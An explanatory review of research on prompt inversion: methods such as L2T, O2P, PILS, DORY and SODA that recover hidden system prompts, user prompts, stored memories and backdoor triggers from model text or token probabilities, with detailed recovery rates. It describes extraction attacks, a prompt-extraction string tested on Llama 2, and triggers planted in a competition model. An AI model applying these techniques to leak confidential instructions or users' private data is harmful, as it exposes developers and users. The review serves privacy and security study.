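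In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the system prompt of eight commercial models, told the models to keep it secret, and sent them harmless, unrelated requests. For each model, they fine-tuned a small language model to infer the digits from the replies. These small models recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The small models could infer nothing about numbers of four or more digits from the replies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano.

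These are best-case results, because the researchers report the combination of requests and decoder that worked best for each model. The observer also has to know the number's length. A four-digit number is only 13.3 bits, less than a single token of Llama 2's vocabulary can carry.

The instruction to keep the number secret seems to cause much of the leak. The models tend to avoid the number, and the decoder can detect that avoidance. The decoder identified 5% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt contained a one-line instruction, and 64% when it contained a long confidentiality policy. The high recovery rates are therefore weak evidence of how well ordinary parts of a prompt survive in text.

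Another test by Fairoze and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 stored memories about fictional users, including health conditions and financial events, and had it carry out routine writing tasks. A classifier trained on such outputs then predicted whether a particular fact was in the memories. It detected 64% of the facts that were there, but also reported 32% of those that weren't. At a stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the facts. A general-purpose model that looked only for facts stated or implied in the text detected 8% at the same false alarm rate.

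## Do probabilities over many steps reveal more than the text they produce?

L2T uses the probabilities from only one step, while O2P uses the text of whole replies. PILS, the 2025 inverter from Nazir and colleagues, uses the probabilities behind each successive token of a reply. It recovered 51.1% of Llama 2 7B Chat's prompts exactly on the held-out part of Instructions-2M, more than twice the rate of either older method. Those probabilities also show which words the model wrote, so the result doesn't settle whether they reveal more than the text. Testing that would require training the same inverter on the words alone.

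### How PILS works

PILS recovers a prompt in four steps:

1. The target model writes a greedy reply. At each generation step $t$, the program records the logprobs of the same 4,196 randomly chosen tokens and of one reference token.
2. It subtracts the reference token's logprob from the others. The result $v_t$ is the hidden state $h_t$ multiplied by a fixed matrix $A$, so in exact arithmetic this compression loses nothing.
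3. A small adapter network turns each $v_t$ into a vector $c_t$ of 768 numbers, the size that T5-base accepts.
4. T5's encoder reads the vectors for all $T$ steps as if they were a sentence of $T$ words, and its decoder writes the prompt.

In symbols:

$$v_t = A h_t, \qquad c_t = \mathrm{Adapter}(v_t), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(c_1,\dots,c_T)\big)$$

The third step can lose information. A linear adapter could keep at most 768 independent combinations of the numbers in $v_t$. Nazir and colleagues use a non-linear adapter to limit the loss, but the adapter still has to learn which differences between hidden states to keep.

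The compressed vectors for 16 steps of two million replies took up more than 500 gigabytes, while the full distributions would have needed nearly 4 terabytes. Training took about a week on four GPUs.

The vectors also determine the words of the greedy reply, because each $v_t$ fixes the logits up to a constant and the greedy token is the one with the largest logit. PILS therefore has access in principle to everything that a reader of that text could learn. But it isn't given the text itself, so it would have to learn to recognise the words from the vectors.

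This input would cost an outsider much more to collect than text. Nazir and colleagues estimate that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, PILS needs fewer logprobs than L2T for replies of up to 21 steps, but almost three times as many at 64 steps. An outsider may have to send several requests to get each logprob.

### Three kinds of input

The table gives exact-match rates for prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat. The L2T scores are for the better variant, and the version of PILS was trained on 32 steps and tested with 64.

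| Inverter | What it reads | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | one full distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| O2P | 64 sampled replies of up to 64 tokens each | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | compressed distributions along 64 tokens of one greedy reply | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

PILS did best on all three test sets, although it had the distributions for only 64 tokens per prompt and O2P had up to 4,096 tokens of text. Some of PILS's lead over O2P could come from training, because Zhang and colleagues trained O2P on only 30,000 prompts, while PILS was trained with 100 passes over about two million.

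The effect of additional steps is easier to isolate, because one-step PILS had the same architecture and training prompts as the multi-step version. Using more steps doubled the exact-match rate on familiar prompts and raised it almost twentyfold on code.

### Code requests and refusals

The better of the two older methods differs between the unfamiliar test sets. On Alpaca Code, O2P produced twice as many exact matches to the prompts as L2T, but on Anthropic HH it produced fewer than a fifth as many. Both gaps are at least three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. O2P also had the higher BLEU score on Alpaca Code (61.2 against 44.4) and the lower one on Anthropic HH (17.9 against 25.6).

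A natural explanation is that answers to code requests restate the request and refusals don't. Nazir and colleagues print examples that fit. One prompt reads "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array." Llama 2 Chat introduces its answer as "a simple Python script that finds the average of numbers stored in an array". That phrase includes 11 of the prompt's 14 words, and "finds" is a form of a twelfth. In a prompt from Anthropic HH, the user asks for the best way to kill a human being, and the model replies that it can't give advice on killing humans. A reader can infer the subject from this refusal, but not whether the user asked for the best way, the quickest way or a list of ways.

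Anthropic HH also contains harmless questions, such as "How many US presidents have been women?" The reply begins with the statement that zero US presidents have been women, and PILS recovered the question exactly.

These are individual examples, and none of the researchers tested the explanation directly, so it remains an inference. Results from the base version of Llama 2, which was not trained to refuse requests, give it some support. When PILS learned from 16 steps and read 32, it recovered 35.4% of Anthropic HH prompts from the base model and 9.9% from the chat model. On code it did worse on the base model, at 48.1% compared with 56.7%. L2T's rates on Anthropic HH were almost the same for both versions, at 6.3% and 6.6%. These results are roughly what we would expect if refusals kept prompt words out of the later steps. But chat training also changes how a model answers harmless questions,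 so refusals may not be the only reason for the differences.

Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that O2P itself is part of the problem. From single replies by Llama 2 13B to Anthropic HH prompts, O2P recovered 0.8% of the prompts exactly, while Inv²A and GPT-4o each recovered just over 6%, so the replies contained much information about the prompts that O2P did not use. If this was the chat version of the model, as in their main experiments, text can match the 6.6% that L2T recovered from a single distribution of the smaller chat model. O2P's training may also have favoured code, since a random sample of 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M would include around 500 coding prompts.

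The advantage of a single distribution on Anthropic HH also depends on which L2T variant is used. The weaker variant recovered 2.0% of these prompts exactly and one-step PILS 1.5%, neither clearly different from O2P's 1.2%, and O2P had a higher BLEU than both. On code, O2P beat all three one-step inverters. The advantage of text on code is therefore well supported, but the evidence for a single distribution's advantage on Anthropic HH comes from one optimised inverter and a test of about 240 prompts. The published scores average over refused and answered prompts, and scoring the two groups separately would test the refusal explanation directly.

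### When each word becomes recoverable

Nazir and colleagues used a heatmap to show how PILS recovers a prompt as the reply gets longer. Each row adds one generation step, each column is a prompt token, and each cell shows the probability PILS gives to the true token. The inverter was trained on 16 steps, and the heatmap covers 1 to 23.

In an example from *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", and Llama 2 Chat answers, "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal experiences or emotions, including fear." PILS recovers much of the prompt after a few steps, but it recovers "felt" only when the reply reaches "have" and "afraid" only when the reply reaches "fear".

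Someone with only the text could also connect "fear" with "afraid", though "scared" or "frightened" would fit equally well. The distribution at that step includes a probability for each of these words, which may have helped PILS choose. A reader would have no reason to guess "felt" from "have". The model may have been choosing between "I don't have" and "I don't feel", and a raised probability for "feel" may have revealed the prompt's verb. This is a guess, since the heatmap doesn't show the probabilities of words the model didn't choose.

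The researchers conclude that later steps help because models tend to echo their prompts. Base models often repeat them word for word, while chat models paraphrase them. The heatmaps illustrate this with individual prompts and don't show how often repetition makes a word recoverable.

Two text-based methods provide evidence over many prompts that repeated words matter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *DORY*, measured how uncertain three chat models were about each token they wrote, using the negative logarithm of its probability:

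$$u_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the reply before token $i$. For tokens that also occurred in the prompt, uncertainty was 40% to 61% lower than for other tokens. Ye and colleagues measured the attention their inverter's decoder gave to words shared by the prompt and the reply. This was 1.46 times the average for all words without the trained encoder and 1.70 times with it.

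Repetition therefore helps both inverters that use text and those that use probabilities. It can explain why a longer output is more useful, but not, by itself, why PILS beats O2P. When a model repeats the whole prompt, probabilities aren't needed. On base Llama 2, Morris and colleagues tried 20 strings designed to make the model reveal its prompt. The best string, which was chosen after the results were known, recovered 61.5% of Alpaca Code prompts and 64.5% of Anthropic HH prompts exactly. PILS recovered 48.1% and 35.4% from the same model.

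### Reading further than in training

PILS can read more steps than it saw in training, and usually does better when it does. These are its exact-match rates on Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
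| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

On code, giving the inverter probabilities from 32 steps instead of 16 more than doubled its exact match rate without retraining. An inverter trained on 32 steps scored only 3 points higher. For the two versions of Llama 2, the gains from 16 to 32 steps range from 3 to 33 points across the test sets, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 27.

The reply about the average of an array suggests why code benefits so much. It begins with "Sure! Here is" and then restates the request. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the sixteenth token is "in", and "array" comes two steps later. An inverter that stops after 16 steps never receives the distribution for "array", while one that uses 32 steps receives the distributions for the entire restatement. This would also explain why token F1 on code rose only from 82.9 to 92.2 between 16 and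 32 steps, since recovering one or two missing words adds little to token F1 but can turn a near miss into an exact match. Most of the restatement would be over by step 32, which may be why 64 steps added less than a point.

Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS can handle longer inputs because of how T5 represents position. T5 encodes the distance between items instead of learning a separate vector for each position, so the fortieth step does not need an untrained vector. T5 had also learned to read longer sequences before it was trained as an inverter. However, the inverter trained on a single step did not improve when given more steps, probably because it had never learned to combine information from different steps.

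### The same inverter on another model

PILS loses its advantage when the prompts come from a model that it wasn't trained on. Nazir and colleagues took the 16-step inverter for Llama 2 7B Chat and applied it to Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another company with a different vocabulary. The table gives token F1:

| Inverter | Target model | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
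|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILS | Llama 2 7B Chat (used in training) | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| PILS | Llama 2 13B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| PILS | Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| O2P | Llama 2 7B Chat (used in training) | 79.5 | 80.3 | 42.7 |
| O2P | Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

With the change to Mistral, PILS dropped 46 points on Instructions-2M and O2P dropped 18. O2P used 64 replies, while PILS used the distributions from 16 steps of one reply. But the same was true on Llama 2 7B Chat, where PILS did better on all three test sets, so the amount of text alone can't explain the reversal.

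PILS can't read Mistral's output directly, so the researchers convert it first. Llama 2 and Mistral have 24,184 tokens in common. The program takes Mistral's logprobs for these tokens, $\ell_{\text{shr}}$, and the corresponding rows of Llama's output matrix, $W_{\text{shr}}$. It then looks for the Llama hidden state $x$ that comes closest to producing the same values:

$$\min_x \ \lVert W_{\text{shr}}\,x - \ell_{\text{shr}} \rVert^2$$

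It calculates a complete Llama distribution from $x$ and passes the compressed version to PILS. With 24,184 equations and 4,096 unknowns, usually no hidden state fits exactly. PILS therefore receives an approximation of Mistral's distribution, and some of the loss may come from the conversion.

The difference in vocabulary is probably not the main cause, because PILS still lost 37 points of token F1 on Llama 2 13B, which uses the same vocabulary as the 7B model. The large benefit of reading many steps almost disappeared on the 13B chat model, where L2T scored 43.6, just 4 points below PILS. On Anthropic HH, L2T was ahead by 32.5 to 23.8.

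Nazir and colleagues speculate that PILS learns features specific to its target model, which help on that model but mislead the inverter on others. Text contains less numerical detail, so O2P relies on more general clues. Any chat model that answers the array question will probably mention an average and an array, but two models may give different probabilities to thousands of unrelated tokens.

The transfer result may also show whether PILS uses the words of a reply, but that depends on how often the conversion changes the most likely token, which Nazir and colleagues don't report. If the conversion preserves that token at each step, PILS still receives the words of Mistral's reply, and O2P's score shows how much of a prompt can be recovered from such words. PILS's low score would then mean that it relies mainly on other numbers in the distribution. If the conversion often changes the most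 likely token, the words are lost and the low score is weaker evidence about what PILS uses.

In Ye and colleagues' transfer test, O2P also did fairly well with single replies from less similar models. Its token F1 was 60.2 on Llama 2 7B Chat, 50.1 on Llama 3 8B and 46.1 on Qwen2 7B. The exact wording was harder to recover, and exact match fell to zero on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Text inverters can also become too specific to one model. Suhail and colleagues trained PTP from scratch on one model's text, and it did much worse on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. O2P starts from T5, which was already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and this may help it invert replies from unfamiliar models.

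### The missing comparison

To measure what the probabilities add, researchers would need to train the same T5 inverter on the text alone of the same greedy replies, using the same two million prompts for 100 rounds. Nazir and colleagues did not include this control. O2P can't serve as one because it takes sampled replies as input and had far less training.

The closest available text-only comparison for PILS is Morris and colleagues' sample inverter, which uses the text of one reply. It scored a BLEU of 25.6 on Instructions-2M, far below the 79.4 of PILS, but this may underestimate what text can reveal. The sample inverter recovered no prompts exactly, while O2P recovered 4% exactly from single replies in Ye and colleagues' experiments, though the test sets differed. It is also unclear whether the sample inverter's input was sampled or greedy text. Morris and colleagues describe it as samples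 when they introduce the inverter, but as "argmax outputs", meaning greedy text, when they discuss the result.

*DORY* comes closer to a controlled test, because Gao and colleagues compared recovery from the same replies with and without some information from the probabilities. In the first version, they gave GPT-3.5 one of its own greedy replies and five worked examples, and asked it to reconstruct the prompt. In the second, they added a list of hints, which they made by extracting a key sentence from the reply and keeping the tokens whose uncertainty $u_i$ was below the reply's average.

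The researchers measured the result with BLEU-1, which counts only matches of single words. The hints raised the score from 28.4 to 40.9 on Alpaca, the general collection of instructions, and from 23.9 to 45.2 on a collection of mathematics prompts. The program then ran the reconstructed prompt through the model and used the new reply to identify misleading words, which raised the scores to 43.2 and 49.2.

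All the hint words were already in the reply, so the probabilities could only help GPT-3.5 decide which ones to use. Even that may have been useful, but part of the improvement could come from extracting a key sentence, which doesn't require probabilities. On Alpaca, the hints raised ROUGE-L only from 48.1 to 48.5. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that both prompts contain in the same order, so the hints may mainly have helped GPT-3.5 leave out surplus words.

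Nazir and colleagues also compare PILS with *DORY*, reporting a BLEU of 80.5 for PILS and 22.6 for *DORY* on Alpaca. This comparison can't replace the missing control either, because PILS had trained on other Alpaca prompts, while *DORY* involves no training and uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Suhail and colleagues compared PTP only with methods that work from text, so their results don't show how it would perform against PILS.

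If a text-only inverter with PILS's training scored close to 51.1% on Instructions-2M, most of PILS's success would be due to the greedy reply and the amount of training. A much lower score would mean that the probabilities contribute a lot. In a second experiment, researchers could remove the effect of repetition by feeding the target model the same unrelated passage after each hidden prompt and recording its distributions at each token. The words would be identical for every prompt, so anything PILS recovered would have to come from the probabilities.

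## Which parts of a prompt survive best?

Some kinds of content survive much better than others, which scores for whole prompts don't show. L2T, working from one next-token distribution of Llama 2 7B, recovered 76% to 87% of the countries that Morris and colleagues had planted in prompts, but only about 1% of the years and surnames. A prompt's task and topic can usually be recovered from both distributions and generated text. Specific details seem to be recoverable mainly when the reply has to use them, though no experiment has isolated that as the cause.

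### Task, topic and sentence frame

Morris and colleagues print 15 prompts with planted details next to L2T's recoveries. In 13, the recovered prompt sets the same kind of task as the original, such as removing spaces, adding up a bill or judging whether a conclusion follows. The researchers score only three of the 15 planted details as correct. In the two cases where the task changed, a request to say whether "Aung" is a male or female name became a request to calculate an average hexadecimal value, and a question about the day of the week became one about converting a date. The researchers don't describe these examples as a random selection, so the counts are only a rough guide.

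The seven recoveries that they did choose at random, from the ordinary test set, look similar. A question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship came back as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". The clearest case is a question about John Steinbeck:

| Part of the prompt | Original | Recovered by L2T |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Given that | Given that |
| Author | John Steinbeck | J.D. Salinger |
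| Book | *Of Mice and Men* | *The Catcher in the Rye* |
| Year of publication | 1937 | 1951 |
| Question | can it be concluded that | can it be concluded that |
| Prize | Nobel Prize in Literature | Pulitzer Prize for Fiction |

L2T kept the sentence's structure and filled each slot with the right kind of detail, but every detail is wrong. The details are consistent with each other, since Salinger's novel appeared in 1951, but the researchers point out that T5 has learned Wikipedia well and could have supplied the year itself. Consistency among the details in a recovered prompt is therefore no sign that they are correct. The researchers also checked the raw probabilities and found that they favoured neither title. This makes sense, because the answer to both questions is no, and the model can give it without mentioning either book.

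In all seven examples, L2T also correctly identified whether the prompt ended with a punctuation mark. The next token depends heavily on this, especially for a base model, which might add a missing question mark first. Skapars and colleagues found a related effect when they used SODA on strings of random tokens, which have no topic or grammar. It recovered the first and last tokens more often than those in the middle. They believe the output retains most information about the last token, but they have no explanation for why the first token is also recovered more often.

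The frames in the test with planted details came from Instructions-2M, so L2T had probably seen many similar sentences in training, while most of the planted names were new to it. Part of the frames' advantage therefore probably comes from L2T guessing familiar wording.

O2P, which works from text, also keeps the subject of a question but is less faithful to its form. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt begins "When studying for a test" and asks which method "has been shown to be the most effective". From Llama 2 Chat's replies, O2P recovered "What is the most effective study method for a test?" This question would get much the same answer as the original, so the replies may contain little evidence of the original phrasing. From GPT-3.5's replies, O2P recovered a question about the most effective study method that didn't mention a test.

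### Names, dates and numbers

For the test with planted details, Morris and colleagues took facts about people from two collections of biographies. Wikibio's biographies come from Wikipedia, and Synthbio's are artificial. The researchers inserted the facts into hand-written templates and had L2T recover each prompt from one distribution. The table gives the percentage of details that it recovered exactly, with standard errors:

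| Detail | Llama 2 7B, Synthbio | Llama 2 7B, Wikibio | Llama 2 7B Chat, Synthbio | Llama 2 7B Chat, Wikibio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2 ± 1.5 | 75.7 ± 1.5 | 84.2 ± 1.6 | 75.7 ± 1.6 |
| Nationality | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 34.2 ± 2.1 | 64.8 ± 2.4 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| Month | 15.0 ± 3.3 | 17.7 ± 3.4 | 15.8 ± 3.3 | 7.7 ± 2.3 |
| Day | 9.0 ± 1.6 | 13.8 ± 1.7 | 7.4 ± 1.5 | 12.5 ± 1.7 |
| First name | 5.9 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 0.8 | 5.6 ± 0.8 | 3.6 ± 0.7 |
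| Last name | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.4 |
| Year | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 1.4 ± 0.4 |

The order is nearly the same in all four columns. The scores for months are the least certain, since their standard errors imply only about 120 to 135 prompts per column, compared with 300 or more for the other details. A random guess at the month would be right 8% of the time, so L2T did only somewhat better than chance in three columns and no better in the fourth.

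The printed examples reveal some quirks in the scoring:

| Detail | Original prompt | Recovered prompt | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | State the capital city of Uzbekistan. | State the capital city of Uzbekistan. | yes |
| Day | Task: Find out what day of the week is it on 01. 01 | (a request to put the date 01/01/2018 into another format) | yes |
| Month | Published November Please remove spaces between words. | Displaying 1 to 12 of 12 Please remove spaces between words. | no |
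| Month | Registration feb 21:15 Make this lower case | Registration 28 February 2011 20:39 Make this lower case | no |
| Year | Registration 1918 21:15 Make this lower case | Registration 2 August 2005 18:13 Make this lower case | no |
| Nationality | What challenges did the Qatari independence movement face? | What challenges did the Quakerism movement face? | no |

A detail apparently counts as correct if the same characters occur anywhere in the recovered prompt. The day "01" passes because it occurs in "01/01/2018", although the task has changed. A day such as "20" could pass by accident in any prompt that mentions 2018, so the scores for days may be too high. But "feb" fails although L2T returned "February", and in another example "egyptian" fails because L2T wrote "Egyptian".

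Capital letters probably explain part of the gap between the two collections. In the printed examples, the names, nationality and month from Wikibio are in lower case, while those from Synthbio are capitalised. If L2T usually writes "Egyptian" with a capital, its score will leave out many Wikibio nationalities that it recovered. The Synthbio score of about 65% is therefore the better estimate for nationalities. Capitals can't explain the whole gap, since the Wikibio score for months on the base model is no lower than the Synthbio score.

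Exact scoring also gives no credit for near misses. L2T turned "Andrejs Kisins" into "André", "Bessy" into "Betty" and "raoul" into "Ray". Each wrong name begins with the same letters as the right one, which seems unlikely to be chance, even in so few examples. For "jack bruton" it recovered only the first name. The inverter evidently receives some information about names, though it can rarely reconstruct the whole name.

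### Why countries survive and months don't

Rarity is one possible explanation, because an inverter can guess a common item more easily than a rare one. Morris and colleagues note that Instructions-2M contains only a narrow range of personal information, and suggest that more varied training data might help. Rarity is a good explanation for surnames, because there are so many of them, but a poor one for months. There are 12 months and about 200 countries, yet L2T recovered countries from the base model four to six times as often as months. It also recovered almost no years, although there have been roughly as many years since 1800 as there are countries today.

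Familiarity may still matter, apart from the number of possibilities. In one example, the researchers' template replaced a name in only one of two places, so the prompt asks how much Sally will spend if Qahtani buys three loaves of bread at \$2 each. Neither name affects the answer. L2T returned a similar problem about Sally buying candy and chips, with no mention of Qahtani. Sally is very common in such problems, so L2T may have guessed the name without any evidence from the distribution.

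The other explanation is that a detail survives when the output depends on it. L2T reads only the distribution for the first token of the reply, so that token would have to depend on the detail. If a model answers the question about Uzbekistan directly, its first word is "Tashkent", which leaves little doubt about the country. The month in "Published November" also appears in the correct answer, "PublishedNovember", but that answer starts with "Published" whatever the month is. An inverter that reads later steps, such as PILS, might therefore recover the month easily, but nobody has published this test with PILS.

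Parts of a prompt also differ in how much the output depends on them. To decide whether "frederiksen" is a male or female name, the model has to use the name, but the answer can only be one of two options. Many thousands of names would lead to the answer "male", so even a very confident answer does little to identify the right one. L2T recovered the task but gave the name as "christian doe".

Position is a third possibility. In both printed examples with countries, the country is the last word of the prompt, and SODA found last tokens easier to recover than middle ones. But position can't be the whole explanation, because L2T recovered neither "Aung" nor "frederiksen", which also came at the end of their prompts.

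The test can't separate these explanations because the printed countries appear in questions about geography and the printed months in instructions for editing text. A fairer test would put each kind of detail into each kind of task. For example, it could include a request to put "Uzbekistan" in lower case and a question about which season November falls in. If dependence is the explanation, L2T should often lose the country and recover the month in these prompts.

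A prompt that Zhang and colleagues print comes close to such a comparison, although with text instead of a distribution. It asks for a suitable title for a news item in which IBM announces on a Thursday that it intends to buy a company called Venetica. O2P tried to recover the prompt from the replies of four models. All four recoveries include both company names, and none includes "Thursday". A headline needs the company names but not the day. This is only one prompt, but the result is hard to explain by rarity, because there are only seven days of the week and "Venetica" must have been rare or absent in O2P's training prompts.

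### Private details in SODA's search

SODA isn't trained on prompts, so it can't favour items for being common in its training data. Skapars and colleagues used it to look for personal information in 5,000 synthetic texts of 15 to 24 tokens, with TinyStories-33M as the target model. The dataset labels each private token by type, and they counted a token as recovered only if SODA put it in the right position.

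| Type of token | Tokens in the texts | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 77,228 | 2,260 | 2.9% |
| **All private types** | **20,272** | **139** | **0.7%** |
| First name | 2,935 | 29 | 1.0% |
| Surname | 1,613 | 20 | 1.2% |
| Username | 1,520 | 15 | 1.0% |
| ID card number | 1,374 | 15 | 1.1% |
| City | 1,329 | 8 | 0.6% |
| Telephone number | 1,251 | 11 | 0.9% |
| Social security number | 1,237 | 1 | 0.1% |
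| Account number | 1,140 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Password | 1,040 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Email address | 1,010 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Postcode | 965 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Tax number | 938 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Street | 901 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Driving licence number | 866 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Date of birth | 829 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Building number | 713 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Credit card number | 611 | 2 | 0.3% |

SODA recovered ordinary tokens four times as often as private ones. The differences between types of private token are mostly too small to interpret, since many of the counts are below ten and several tokens may come from one text. First names and surnames were not recovered less often than other private details, unlike in the test with L2T.

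A name or card number usually consists of several tokens, so the 139 tokens also don't amount to 139 secrets. SODA recovered none of the 5,000 texts completely. The researchers conclude that only someone with a very large collection of outputs could threaten people's privacy this way. Still, the output did reveal something, since guessing tokens at random would be expected to find less than one of the 20,272. The next best search method found 54 private tokens. A trained inverter found four, all from passwords, possibly because passwords resemble its training prompts, which were random strings.

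Part of the difficulty may come from the target model, TinyStories-33M, whose training text, children's stories, probably contained few ID numbers. SODA also recovered short excerpts from such stories more often than excerpts from Reddit comments (87.6%), and it recovered random strings least often. Skapars and colleagues speculate that a model's output contains more information about the kind of text it was trained on. If so, a model trained on text from across the web might reveal more about private details in its prompts than TinyStories-33M does.

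SODA recovered some very unusual strings when the output depended on them completely. The organisers of a 2023 competition had trained Pythia-1.4B, another small open model, to respond to secret triggers with specific harmful outputs. Given the output logits, SODA found six of these triggers exactly in under 1,000 iterations. Four were strings of five unrelated words, and two were jumbles of letters and digits. This fits the idea that how much the output depends on a string matters more than how rare the string is. However, the researchers give no success rate for the experiment, and the triggers were shorter than the texts with private data.

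### Answer options

Many prompts in Instructions-2M end with a list of possible answers. One of the seven random recoveries by L2T was of such a prompt, a question about whether the sentence "They was playing soccer in the park" is grammatical, with the options "unacceptable" and "acceptable". L2T recovered everything, including the mistake in the sentence and the order of the options. Both options are plausible first words of the answer, so even a single next-token distribution could contain clear evidence of them.

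From text, O2P usually recovers that there was a choice, but often changes the choices. Zhang and colleagues print four prompts with complete lists of options and the recoveries from four models' replies. The table counts the options that O2P recovered in the same words, apart from small changes such as a different verb ending:

| Prompt | Options | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B |
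|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best way to clean a dirty pan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Where a speaker comes from | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of the sun coming out | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whether to recommend an app | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

O2P was trained only on Llama's replies, which probably explains some of Llama's lead. O2P sometimes repeats an option. In the version of the pan question recovered from Llama's replies, both choices are to soak the pan in soapy water. It also drops options, such as "None of the above choices" in the question about the speaker. In that same recovery, it added "(drumroll please)", which was not in the prompt and must have come from the replies.

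The question about the app contains the review "Nice Good apk", which O2P recovered exactly from the replies of Llama, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. An inverter is unlikely to guess such odd wording, so the replies must have quoted the review, an example of the echoing that Nazir and colleagues observed.

### Formatting rules

No inversion study appears to score formatting rules separately. *DORY* (Gao et al.), for example, reports several measures of word overlap and semantic similarity, all for whole prompts. The available evidence is individual examples, and the best examples of recovery from generated text are system prompts.

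Some rules can be visible in a single distribution because, much like a list of options, they determine the first word of the reply. One of Morris and colleagues' templates contains a rule to output "male" or "female", and L2T recovered this rule word for word in one of two printed examples. In another prompt, it recovered the closing words "Yes, no, or maybe?" exactly.

Rules about the layout or style of a longer reply did much worse when Zhang and colleagues used O2P on real system prompts. Three of their printed examples contain several such rules:

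| System prompt | What O2P recovered | Rules that it lost |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | the name, and tasks such as explaining code and writing tests | plan in pseudocode first, put the code in a single block, use Markdown |
| A trapped AI with access to a Linux terminal | the role and the wish to escape | type only commands, never explain, never break character |
| An expert front-end developer | the role and all four programming technologies | answer in the language of the question, never admit ignorance |

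The recovered prompts contain only vague possible traces of the rules. One recovery for Copilot includes the phrase "accurate and concise assistance", which might reflect an instruction to keep answers short. One for the trapped AI refers to responding with lines of code. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 prompts from the same collection did not recover the rules in any of the three cases.

Part of the reason may be that a model can follow a rule without repeating its wording. A model told to use Markdown does so without writing "Markdown", so an inverter would have to infer the word from the layout of the reply. But a model that answers a question about Angular, one of the four technologies, will normally write "Angular", which the inverter can copy.

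The experiment also gave the rules little chance to affect the replies. Each of the four queries asked for a numbered list of 16 short items, such as sentences describing the assistant or questions a user could ask it. A model answering these queries has no reason to write a code block or a plan in pseudocode. Asking Copilot for a program would have shown much more about the rules' effect.

O2P's training is another possible cause. It was trained on system prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real applications, and the ones printed in the paper mostly describe what an assistant can do. O2P may therefore have learned to write such descriptions regardless of the replies. The examples don't show which of these causes matters most.

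A more direct test would use pairs of system prompts that differ in a single rule. A reader would see replies to both and say which prompt contained the rule. This would measure whether the rule leaves evidence in the text, without requiring an inverter to write out the rule. Holtzman and West did something similar with secret words in stories.

### Worked examples and quoted material

Developers often put worked examples in a prompt to show the model how to handle an input. Zhang and colleagues warn that O2P may fail to recover such examples exactly, but they did not measure this. Most user prompts in these experiments would have had little room for worked examples, since L2T and O2P handle at most 64 tokens of a user prompt.

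Examples in a prompt are probably hard to recover from the model's output. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then asks about a fourth. The model's answer will show what the labels are, and a longer answer may discuss the fourth review. The model doesn't have to mention the first three. They may make it more likely to choose the right label, but many other sets of reviews would have the same effect.

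Recovery of other material in prompts gives a rough idea of what to expect. One user pasted part of a Python program and asked what the model thought of it. The first line imports the functions `route`, `run` and `template` from the Bottle library, and the second imports `addCalc` from another file. O2P reproduced the first line word for word but did not recover `addCalc` or the rest of the code. After fine-tuning, it described the first line in sentences and listed `template` twice.

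Definitions and limits can also be lost. One prompt contains a question about whether a text has double entendres, followed by an explanation of the term. O2P recovered the request but not the explanation, which was probably unnecessary because the model had already learned the term. Another prompt contains an instruction to fill each blank with a single word. O2P recovered the task but not the one-word limit, producing "the correct words for each blank space" instead.

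### Instructions that wait for a keyword

Some instructions apply only under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues give an invented system prompt that tells a model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters "CHANGE". They argue that their method, O2P, would recover only the analyst role unless the person collecting the replies knew the keyword, because without it every reply comes from the analyst and nothing in the text suggests a second role. They did not test this in an experiment.

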